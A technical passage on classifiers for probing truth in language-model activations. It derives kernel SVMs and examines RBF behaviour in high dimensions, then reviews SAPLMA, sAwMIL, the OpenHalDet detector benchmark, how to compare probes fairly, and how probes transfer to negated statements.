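A linear classifier can use products of coordinates if they are computed in advance. A transformation $\phi$ turns each activation $x$ into a longer vector $\phi(x)$ that includes these products, and a linear SVM trains on the longer vectors. But 4,096 coordinates have about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products, and more than 11 billion products of three. A kernel lets the SVM use these products without writing them out.

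To see why, take the SVM's optimisation problem and write the hinge loss of statement $i$ as $\xi_i$:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad t_i\bigl(w\cdot\phi(x_i) + b\bigr) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to the first constraint for each statement and $\mu_i \ge 0$ to the second. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$, $b$ and $\xi_i$ to zero gives three conditions:

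$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i\,\phi(x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i = 0, \qquad \alpha_i + \mu_i = C$$

Since $\mu_i$ can't be negative, no $\alpha_i$ can exceed $C$. Substituting the conditions back into the problem eliminates $w$, $b$ and $\xi$ and leaves the dual form:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_i\alpha_j t_i t_j\;\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i = 0$$

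The transformed activations now appear only in dot products. A kernel is a function $K(x, z)$ that computes $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(z)$ directly from the original vectors. For two points $x = (u, v)$ and $z = (u', v')$, squaring the ordinary dot product gives

$$(uu' + vv')^2 = u^2u'^2 + 2\,(uv)(u'v') + v^2v'^2$$

This is the dot product of $(u^2, \sqrt{2}\,uv, v^2)$ with the corresponding vector for $z$. The middle coordinate supplies the product needed to separate the four points. Computing this kernel for a full activation still takes only one dot product and one squaring, although it covers all 8.4 million squares and products.

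The score of a new activation is

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i\,K(x_i, x) + b$$

The probe thus compares the new activation with those of its training statements, raising the score for similarity to true statements and lowering it for similarity to false ones. As in the linear SVM, only the support vectors have a non-zero $\alpha_i$.

The RBF kernel, short for radial basis function and also called the Gaussian kernel, is

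$$K(x, z) = \exp\bigl(-\gamma\lVert x - z\rVert^2\bigr)$$

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two identical activations and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, faster when $\gamma$ is larger. Its feature map $\phi(x)$ has infinitely many coordinates, so it can't be written out in full.

### Solving the four points with an RBF kernel

Set $\gamma$ to 0.5. Neighbouring corners of the square have a squared distance of 4, so their similarity is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. For opposite corners the squared distance is 8 and the similarity is $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. By symmetry the four weights $\alpha_i$ are equal and $b$ can be zero. With weights of 1, the score at (1, 1) is

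$$1 + 0.018 - 0.135 - 0.135 \approx 0.75$$

The first two terms come from the true statements, including (1, 1) itself, and the other two from the false ones. The score at (−1, −1) is the same, and both false statements score −0.75, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

When $C = 1$, the solution has weights of 1. At $C = 1.34$, the weights reach 1.34 and the scores reach ±1, the edges of the margin. Increasing $C$ further changes nothing, because no statement then violates the margin.

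With weights of 1, the score at any other point is

$$s(u, v) = 4\,e^{-(u^2+v^2+2)/2}\,\sinh u\,\sinh v$$

The hyperbolic sine has the same sign as its argument, so the score always has the sign of $uv$ and the boundary consists of the two coordinate axes. The probe has in effect learned to multiply $u$ and $v$. However, the exponential factor makes the score shrink toward zero far from the training points. At (4, 4) it is only 0.0001, although this point is in the same quadrant as (1, 1). A linear probe's score would usually keep growing in that direction. An RBF probe with a non-zero $b$ classifies all sufficiently distant activations the same way, depending only on the sign of $b$.

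### What C and gamma do

$C$ limits how much any single statement can contribute to the score. With a large $C$, the boundary can bend around individual statements, including mislabelled ones. $\gamma$ determines how far a statement's influence reaches. For the four points, the score at a true corner with weights of 1 is $(1 - e^{-4\gamma})^2$:

| $\gamma$ | Similarity of neighbouring corners | Similarity of opposite corners | Score at a true corner | Weight needed for a score of 1 |
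|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.748 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.033 | 30 |
| 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.0004 | 2,550 |

At $\gamma = 5$ the probe has almost memorised the four points, and its score falls to 0.08 at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between (1, 1) and the centre. At $\gamma = 0.005$ all the similarities are close to 1, so the true and false contributions nearly cancel. The weights then have to be very large, which a small $C$ doesn't allow.

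Keerthi and Lin, in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel*, derived the limiting behavior of the RBF SVM for general training data with one class larger than the other. When $\gamma$ becomes very large and $C$ is large enough, the SVM classifies every training example correctly and assigns the rest of the space to the larger class. When $\gamma$ approaches zero and $C$ stays fixed, it assigns everything to the larger class. But if $C$ grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$ as $\gamma$ approaches zero, the RBF SVM turns into a linear SVM.

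A thorough search over $C$ and $\gamma$ therefore includes the linear SVM as a limiting case. If an RBF probe does much worse than a linear SVM on held-out statements of the same kind, the search was probably too narrow. Keerthi and Lin suggest first finding the best penalty for a linear SVM and then varying $\gamma$ while keeping $\gamma C$ constant. On ten datasets this took 54 settings instead of 441, and test error was never more than 1.2 percentage points higher. But their datasets had 2 to 300 input coordinates, far fewer than an activation has.

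### Distances in thousands of dimensions

Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates, each standardised to a variance of 1. The squared distance between two activations then averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of only about 181. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a typical similarity is $e^{-4096}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so each activation is similar only to itself. A common default for standardised data is to set $\gamma$ to one divided by the number of coordinates, here 1/4,096. The typical similarity is then 0.135, and nearly all pairs fall between 0.12 and 0.15.

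Whether two statements have the same truth value hardly affects the kernel similarity between their activations. If the average true and false activations are four standard deviations apart, a good linear probe has an AUROC above 0.99. Yet the squared distance between a true and a false activation is, on average, only 16 larger than between two true ones, which lowers their similarity from 0.1353 to 0.1348. A single comparison is almost uninformative, so a kernel probe has to combine small differences across many training statements.

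A small $\gamma$ makes it even harder for the probe to multiply two features. In the four-point example, with a $\gamma$ of 1/4,096 and weights of 1, the score is about 0.000001, so the weights would have to be about a million to reach the margin. A $\gamma$ small enough to keep the similarities away from zero therefore makes the probe almost linear unless $C$ is very large.

Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima (2019), in *Bias-corrected support vector machine with Gaussian kernel in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings*, studied SVMs on data with far more dimensions than examples. In a simulation with up to 2,000 dimensions, the distances from each class's centre became increasingly alike, so each class lay close to the surface of a sphere. They proved that when similarities between examples approach constants in this way and the classes are not too far apart, every training example becomes a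 support vector. Ikeda (2006), in *Effects of Kernel Function on Nu Support Vector Machines in Extreme Cases*, found that the solution for a variant of the SVM is close to the transformed examples' centre of gravity when those examples are almost at right angles to one another, as they are with a very large $\gamma$. In both cases, training no longer selects a few statements near the boundary.

Nakayama and colleagues also showed that classes of unequal size or scatter can bias the score so strongly that the SVM assigns every new example to one class, and they derived a correction. But an RBF SVM can also use unequal scatter to separate two classes with the same mean, because they lie on spheres of different radii. If the activations of false statements scattered more widely than those of true ones, an RBF probe could detect falsehoods without any truth direction. That would be useful in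 a detector, but the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that the model has such a direction.

The coordinates of real activations are correlated, which weakens all these effects. If the variance were spread evenly over 100 directions, squared distances would vary by about 14% around their average, instead of 2%. The number of statements relative to the 4,096 coordinates also matters. There are only 354 Spanish translations, but 6,084 True-False statements. It therefore makes sense to measure the typical squared distance between training activations and search for $\gamma$ over several powers of ten on either side of its inverse. Reducing the activations to fewer coordinates first also helps, if the reduction keeps the ones that matter for truth.

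### Two hidden units

A multilayer probe learns the extra coordinates that a kernel fixes in advance. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then usually applies the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Without this nonlinear step, a probe with any number of layers would still be linear, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

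Two hidden units are enough for the four points:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; u + v), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -u - v), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 1 = |u + v| - 1$$

| $(u, v)$ | Label | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | true | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | false | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | false | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first unit responds only to the true affirmative statement and the second only to the true negated one. The boundary is a pair of parallel lines, $u + v = 1$ and $u + v = -1$, and the probe classifies every point between them as false.

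This rule differs from the one the RBF probe learned. At (3, −0.5) the network's score is 1.5, so it labels the point true, while the RBF probe labels it false because $uv$ is negative. A second network with the score $1 - |u - v|$ also classifies the four points correctly, but its score at (3, −0.5) is −2.5. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so which one training produces may depend on the random initial weights. Keerthi and Lin note that the SVM's dual problem, by contrast, has exactly one solution for each choice of $C$ and $\gamma$ when the kernel is RBF and the training examples are distinct. A fair comparison should therefore train a multilayer probe several times and report how much the results vary.

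Hidden layers also can't make up for missing training data. If every training statement is affirmative, the training data contain only the corners (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The coordinate $u$ separates these on its own, so the probe can fit the data without taking polarity into account.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell trained their multilayer probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), on affirmative statements like these. They first posted their paper in April 2023, before most of the work on linear truth probes, and SAPLMA has been a common reference point since.

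The network passes an activation with 4,096 coordinates through hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units, and a logistic function converts the final score into a probability. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They didn't tune any of these settings. For each held-out topic, they trained the network three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracy.

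They did this for two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, each with 32 layers. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the six topics.

| Layer | OPT-6.7b | Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5 | 71.1 |

With the same classifier, results differ by up to 18 percentage points depending on the language model and layer. The best figures, 71% and 83%, are slightly optimistic as estimates for new topics, because they come from the layers that did best on the test data. Servedio and colleagues trained 20 probes per layer and obtained averages close to these figures for both models, so the figures aren't due to a lucky training run.

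Accuracy also varied by topic. On layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, it was 92% for cities but 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the language models were trained on more text about cities and companies than about elements and less familiar animals. If so, some of SAPLMA's errors are due to the language models' limited training data on certain topics.

An identical network trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached only 54% accuracy. The classifier's success on the other models' activations must therefore depend partly on what those models computed. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples also gave 54%. No linear probe was tested on the same activations, so the results show that a probe can decode truth from them to some extent, but not whether hidden layers help.

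They also checked whether SAPLMA was memorising its training statements. Its training accuracy on layer 20 of OPT-6.7b averaged 86.4% with the real labels and 62.5% with randomly permuted labels. They concluded that the network lacks the capacity to overfit completely, but it is more likely that five epochs were too few. The training sets contain about 5,000 statements, and a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate random labels on fewer than about 8,000 points. SAPLMA can represent any such boundary, since a pair of ReLU units can pass on a weighted sum unchanged. The test shows how much the network memorises in five epochs, and it could well memorise much more with longer training.

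SAPLMA did better with layer 28 than with layer 20 on the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. At the default threshold, it labelled about 70% of them true, although fewer than half were. Some of the human labels were debatable. For example, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

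Later tests with harder statements gave lower accuracies. Servedio and colleagues replaced the randomly chosen falsehoods with ones that were plausible to the language model. On layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, SAPLMA then reached 74% accuracy when trained on the original statements and 77% when trained on the new ones. They also had the models answer trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. SAPLMA averaged between 55% and 60% accuracy on these answers on every layer they tried, even though it had been trained on answers of the same kind. Without other classifiers for comparison, we can't tell whether the activations contain little information about truth in such cases or SAPLMA fails to extract it.

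### Parameter counts

A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 parameters, and SAPLMA has 266 times as many:

| Connection | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation to first hidden layer | 4,096 × 256 | 256 | 1,048,832 |
| First to second hidden layer | 256 × 128 | 128 | 32,896 |
| Second to third hidden layer | 128 × 64 | 64 | 8,256 |
| Third hidden layer to score | 64 × 1 | 1 | 65 |
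| All | | | 1,090,049 |

That is about 215 parameters per training statement, and 96% of them connect the input to the first hidden layer. Shrinking that layer would therefore reduce the count far more than removing the other two hidden layers.

An RBF SVM has no fixed number of parameters. It learns a bias and one weight per training statement, and it stores the activation of every support vector. In *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, Steinwart proved that with an RBF kernel the share of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the error rate of the best possible classifier. If that rate were 5%, about a tenth of the True-False statements would be support vectors, and the probe would store about 2.5 million numbers. If every statement were one, it would store 25 million. But the person training the SVM sets only $C$ and $\gamma$, and changing these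 can turn a nearly linear probe into one that memorises its training data.

The parameter count also doesn't reflect how training restricts the parameters. A logistic regression has 4,097 parameters whether its penalty is strong or weak, but tuning the penalty changed test AUROC by up to 0.1 in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried to separate non-linearity from size by keeping the number of parameters constant. They studied grammar instead of truth, using a probe that Hewitt and Manning had introduced in 2019. It takes the vectors $h_i$ that BERT computes for the words of a sentence and learns a matrix $B$. The aim is for the distance $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert$ to match the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on.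 White and colleagues replaced the squared distance with its counterpart under an RBF kernel:

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The matrix $B$ is the same size as before, so the new probe has the same number of learned parameters. They tested it on six languages with a multilingual version of BERT. The table gives the percentage of tree links that each probe recovered.

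| Language | Linear | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 |

All six gains are statistically significant. A polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in every language. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly, in a form that suits the RBF kernel. They point out that BERT's attention step uses a similar exponential function to compare words. The match is exact only if the transformed vectors have length 1 and attention applies the same matrix to both words, but BERT uses two different matrices.

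The RBF probe's higher score isn't evidence that the syntax is out of a linear probe's reach. For a given $B$, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does, so both put all pairs of words in the same order. The tree that the probe recovers depends only on this order, so a linear probe with the RBF probe's matrix would recover the same trees and have the same score. The kernel must therefore have helped by leading training to a better $B$, and White and colleagues describe how this could happen. The RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close ones, and these determine the links in the tree. The linear probe's lower score may be a result of its training objective.

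White and colleagues say that their kernel leaves the probe's complexity unchanged, but only if the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity. Their results suggest that this measure isn't sufficient, since two probes with the same number of parameters differed by more than eight percentage points in Tamil. Two truth probes with the same number of parameters could likewise differ in capacity or in how well training uses it. The success of this RBF probe also doesn't imply that an RBF SVM will work well on truth. White and colleagues' probe learns $B$, which can shrink irrelevant coordinates before the kernel compares two vectors, whereas a standard RBF SVM gives all 4,096 standardised coordinates equal weight in the distance, including the many that are irrelevant to truth.

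## Which classifier scores best on statements like those it was trained on?

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared four probes on the same activations. Logistic regression and a linear SVM were the most accurate, the mean-difference probe did reasonably well, and a multilayer probe was weaker. This ranking doesn't support the idea that extra capacity helps on statements like those in the training data. But the comparison was a side check in a study of something else, and it may have been unfair to the multilayer probe.

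### Four probes on instructed answers

Adarsh and colleagues studied how a truth direction changes when the prompt includes context, such as a paragraph of evidence or a film synopsis. They used four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight sets of 500 to 1,736 statements each. The sets include fact-checked claims about geography, politics and science, claims about films, and claims about whether a legal bill matters to a company.

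The models did more than read each statement. One prompt told the model to support the statement and another told it to refute it, and the probes used the activation over the prompt's last token, just before the answer. The label is "true" if the instructed answer is correct:

| Statement | Instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Support | true |
| True | Refute | false |
| False | Support | false |
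| False | Refute | true |

These are the same four points that no line separates, with the instruction in place of polarity. If a linear probe predicts the label well on a balanced set, the language model has presumably already combined the statement's truth with the instruction, so a deep network's hidden layers would add little. Balance matters because if 80% of the statements in a set are false, "refute" is the correct instruction 80% of the time, and a probe could reach 80% accuracy from the instruction alone.

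Adarsh and colleagues plot accuracy across the layers, where it peaks in the middle, but print no values, so the order of the probes is clearer than the size of the gaps. They also don't give the multilayer probe's size or training settings. The smallest sets have 500 statements with two prompts each, which gives 1,000 activations, 800 of them for training. A network as large as SAPLMA would have more than 1,300 parameters per training activation. There are often fewer activations than this, because Adarsh and colleagues dropped a statement if the model disobeyed even one of its prompts. Qwen3-4B, for example, followed the instructions on only 54% of the science claims when the prompt included context. A multilayer probe could easily overfit so few examples, or stop training too early, even if the activations contained something that a linear probe misses.

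### sAwMIL, an SVM with a third answer

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give probes a harder task. Besides true and false statements, their data include statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a probe should label "neither". Their three datasets contain 22,655 statements in total, covering city locations, medical indications and word definitions. They test probes on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

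Their own probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), is a linear SVM that trains on all the tokens of a statement instead of only the last one. Multiple-instance learning is a way of training on groups of examples, called bags, when only the group has a label. Here the bag is a statement and the examples are its tokens. To recognise true statements, sAwMIL trains in three stages:

1. An SVM trains on whole bags. Every token of a false or "neither" statement should score −1 or lower. For a true statement, only the average activation $\bar{x}_B$ of its $|B|$ tokens has to satisfy a constraint: $w\cdot\bar{x}_B + b \ge (2-|B|)/|B| - \xi_B$. With ten tokens, the first term on the right is −0.8, the average of one positive label and nine negative ones. As in an ordinary SVM, $\xi_B$ is the penalised violation.
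2. This SVM scores every token of the true statements. The highest-scoring share, which the researcher sets in advance, becomes positive, but only if those tokens lie in the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative.
3. An ordinary linear SVM trains on the relabelled tokens.

Two more probes do the same for "false" and "neither". A final step rescales the three scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to one, much as Platt scaling does for a single score.

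#### When sAwMIL abstains

sAwMIL then uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of plausible labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reserve about a fifth of each dataset for calibration. For each calibration statement they compute how poorly its correct label $y$ fits the probabilities:

$$s = \frac{1 - (p_y - \max_{k\ne y} p_k)}{2}$$

A confident correct prediction gives a value near 0 and a confident error gives a value near 1. For a new statement, they compute this value for each possible label and compare it with the $n$ calibration values:

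$$\psi_y = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration values} \ge s_y}{1 + n}$$

The set includes every label with $\psi_y$ above 0.1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for "true", 0.07 for "false" and 0.03 for "neither". The value for "true" is then 0.085 and the value for "false" is 0.915. If 40 of 99 calibration values are at least 0.085, $\psi$ for "true" is 0.41 and the set includes it. If only two are at least 0.915, $\psi$ for "false" is 0.03 and the set excludes it. The set also excludes "neither", because its value is even higher than that for "false". The probe outputs "true" because it is the only label in the set. When the set has several labels or none, the probe abstains.

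These sets contain the correct label for at least 90% of statements on average, as long as the calibration and test statements come from the same distribution. Coverage can be lower than 90% among the statements that the probe answers. For example, if half the sets had all three labels and the other half had one label that was right 80% of the time, the sets would contain the correct label for 90% of statements overall.

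#### sAwMIL against simpler probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. For several classes it is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{cn - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\bigl(n^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\bigr)\bigl(n^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\bigr)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of statements, $c$ the number of correct predictions, $p_k$ how often the probe predicts class $k$, and $t_k$ how often that class occurs.

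They compare sAwMIL with an SVM that also learns all three classes but trains only on last tokens, and with probes that learn only true and false. These true/false probes use conformal prediction, and their answer counts as "neither" when the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label. The table gives averages over the language models, mostly calculated from the scores for individual models. The SVM's last-token average for cities covers 15 models. For reference, the bottom row gives the calculated score of a probe that separates true from false perfectly but never answers "neither", and splits the "neither" statements evenly between true and false.

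| Probe | Cities | Medical | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, may abstain | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, answers every statement | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Three-class SVM, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Three-class SVM, all tokens | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Mean difference, last token | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Asking the language model directly | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Perfect on true and false, never "neither" | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

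sAwMIL's scores are highest when it may skip the statements it is unsure about. When it has to answer all of them, as the SVM does, the simpler SVM is slightly ahead on all three datasets. On familiar statements with a known last token, then, the additional stages don't seem to help.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that sAwMIL outperforms the SVM in 46 of 48 combinations of language model and dataset. In that comparison, however, both probes score every token, and the SVM's answer is the class with the highest score on any token. Unlike sAwMIL, the SVM was not trained on tokens such as "city", which come before the statement has a truth value. The result is useful for building a detector that has to find claims in running text, but the comparison is mainly between two sets of training tokens.

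The mean-difference probe's low scores need similar care, because it had no "neither" statements to train on. It used the covariance-corrected direction. Its 0.68 on cities is about what one would expect from a probe that separates true from false almost perfectly but recognises hardly any invented cities. The plotted scores for Llama-3-8B fit this explanation, with true and false city statements well apart and most "neither" statements among them. Most of the probe's deficit on cities is therefore weak evidence of how well a mean difference performs the two-class task. On medical statements, the probe falls well short of the reference point, so it must also be handling true and false statements poorly.

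Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, and concluded that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. But the training procedure alone could produce directions that aren't opposite. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 1) for those that are neither, with equally many of each. True and false are then symmetrical, but the mean-difference direction from the other two classes to "true" is (1.5, −0.5), and the one to "false" is (−1.5, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.8 instead of −1 because both directions also point away from "neither".

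### Comparing whole detectors: OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. Its 17 datasets range from trivia and summaries to mathematics, code and the use of software tools, and its full evaluations cover four language models from the Llama and Qwen families. All detectors share the same prompts, generated answers, labels and main metric (AUROC), which removes many of the differences that make published scores hard to compare.

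The detectors still differ in their inputs. Perplexity uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. EigenScore generates several answers to the same question and measures how consistent their activations are. CCS trains on pairs of activations, and other detectors apply a supervised probe to hidden states. A gap in AUROC between two of these could come from the features, the classifier or both. Researchers would have to train a multilayer head and a linear one on the same features to find out whether the multilayer head is better.

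In the benchmark, access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve detection. Which detectors worked well depended on the task and the language model, so a ranking of classifiers from one dataset and one model may not hold for another. Li and colleagues also found that gathering a detector's evidence often uses more resources than any other step. Running a small multilayer network on stored activations uses few by comparison, so saving resources is rarely a reason to prefer a linear probe.

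The labels are a weaker point. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, compares each answer with reference answers and marks it as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the evaluation leaves out abstentions. If it mislabels a random share $e$ of a balanced set, the measured AUROC is

$$0.5 + (1-2e)(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With 5% wrong labels, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.905. Random errors bring all the detectors' scores closer together without changing their ranking. Systematic errors are worse because a supervised detector can learn them. If GPT-4o-mini tended to reject long answers, a supervised detector could improve its score by learning to reject them too, and a flexible classifier can learn more complicated biases like this.

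### No direct evidence on kernel SVMs

None of these comparisons tested an RBF or polynomial SVM on truth labels. Adarsh and colleagues used a linear SVM, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained only linear probes, explicitly leaving open whether non-linear ones would generalise better or find more complex patterns. White and colleagues saw gains with an RBF kernel, but they were probing for syntax.

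The multilayer probe's weak result isn't a good substitute for testing an RBF SVM, because it could be due to unlucky starting weights or a poor learning rate, neither of which affects an SVM. A well-tuned RBF SVM should at least come close to a linear one on statements like those it was trained on, but whether it can do better is an open question. Testing this on stored activations would take little compute.

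### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of classifiers tunes each one thoroughly and keeps everything else the same, including the activations and their preprocessing. For logistic regression and the linear SVM, tuning means trying penalties over several powers of ten. An RBF SVM also needs a search over $\gamma$, and a multilayer probe needs one over its width, learning rate, penalty and number of epochs. It is better to tune each classifier until further trials stop improving the validation score than to give them all the same number of trials, because 30 trials cover one setting thoroughly but four only sparsely. Poor tuning alone can produce a gap of a few points, so a gap of that size is weak evidence that one classifier is better when the tuning is unreported, as in Adarsh and colleagues' study.

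The best layer may differ between classifiers, so each classifier's layer should be chosen separately, using validation data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report each probe at the layer where it scored highest, apparently on the test statements. Their medical test set has 1,727 statements, so an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. If the errors at 32 layers were independent, the largest overestimate would be about 1.8 points. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could still matter when the top two probes differ by a few hundredths.

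Splitting by fact also takes care. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad keep each pair of city and country on one side of the split, so a statement stays with its negation. But Krasnodar with Russia and Krasnodar with Peru are different pairs, so one can be in the training data and the other in the test data. Splitting by city would prevent this. In Adarsh and colleagues' data, the prompts to support and to refute a statement are nearly identical and have opposite labels, so they should stay together too, but the paper describes the split only as 80–20. The validation data used for tuning should be grouped the same way, or tuning will favour classifiers that memorise.

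Researchers should train the multilayer probe from several random starting points. They should also repeat the whole procedure on several splits of the data, because every classifier's result depends on which statements are in the training set.

Confidence intervals should be for the difference between two classifiers. Suppose that, on 1,000 test statements, classifier A is right on 900 and B on 880. Their separate 95% intervals, 88.1–91.9% and 86.0–90.0%, overlap, which might suggest that the difference is noise. But both classifiers labelled the same statements. If they disagree on only 60 of them, with A right on 40 and B on 20, the standard error of the difference is

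$$\frac{\sqrt{60 - 20^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.008$$

The 95% interval for A's advantage is then 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points, which excludes zero. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give a separate bootstrap interval for each probe. With Llama-3-8B on medical statements, the intervals are 0.84–0.88 for sAwMIL with abstention and 0.82–0.86 for the last-token SVM. A paired interval would be more informative if both probes had to answer the same statements. When several test statements concern the same city, the bootstrap should resample cities instead of statements, because errors on one city tend to occur together.

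Finally, the ranking may depend on the amount of training data. One can check this by plotting a learning curve, training every classifier on, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 statements and testing them all on the same held-out set. The mean-difference probe has little to fit and may lead at 100 statements, while a multilayer probe may need thousands. Adarsh and colleagues' result covers only one training-set size per dataset, usually a small one. A multilayer probe can represent any linear boundary, so if it still trailed the linear probes at several thousand statements, that would suggest a problem with its training or tuning.

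## Which classifier still works on negated, reworded or unfamiliar statements?

So far, no classifier has worked on every kind of unfamiliar statement. When researchers test several classifiers on the same activations, the choice of classifier usually matters less than the language model, the layer and the training statements. A multilayer probe did slightly better than a linear one in one such comparison, but did worse by a larger margin in another. The mean-difference probe and the SVM have sometimes transferred better than logistic regression, but differences in tuning may explain this.

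### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann raised the problem of negation in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, first posted in 2023. They tested linear CCS probes and multilayer probes like SAPLMA, and both kinds failed on negated statements. They considered the failure a weakness of the probing methods, whereas *Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes it to the language models.

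*Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares logistic regression, an SVM, a mean-difference probe and a multilayer probe (hidden layers of 512, 128 and 64 units) on eight Llama models. Each probe is trained on affirmative statements about one topic and then tested on the negated versions of the same statements. A probe counts as successful if its average AUROC over three runs is above 0.5.

| Language model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5, out of six |
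|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

All four probes fail on the two smallest models, and the differences between them are negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, so the choice of classifier makes little difference in either group.

The number of successes is harder to interpret, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts as a success. With only 164 negated statements about animal classes, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.045, so a result of 0.55 on this topic could easily be luck.

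The test also reuses the training facts with their labels reversed. "Krasnodar is in Russia" is a true training statement, and "Krasnodar is not in Russia" is a false test statement. Some failures may therefore occur because the classifier memorised the training facts, rather than because of how the language model represents negation. Testing on topics left out of training, as Bürger and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

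The choice of layer could also explain part of the pattern. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ and how much along the general truth direction $t_G$. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 38% and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounts for about 33%, and with equal shares a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements should perform at chance on negated ones. In the middle layers, $t_G$ has the larger share. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layers 12 and 13 for the two 8B models, so those models' four successes out of six may reflect the layer more than their capability.

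Relative depth also differs between the models. Layer 13 is about a third of the way through Llama-2-13B's 40 layers, while layer 33 is about two fifths of the way through Llama-3.1-70B's 80. If $t_G$ becomes dominant at a similar relative depth in both, the larger model had an advantage because its layer was relatively deeper. Training the same four probes at every layer would separate the effects of depth and capability.

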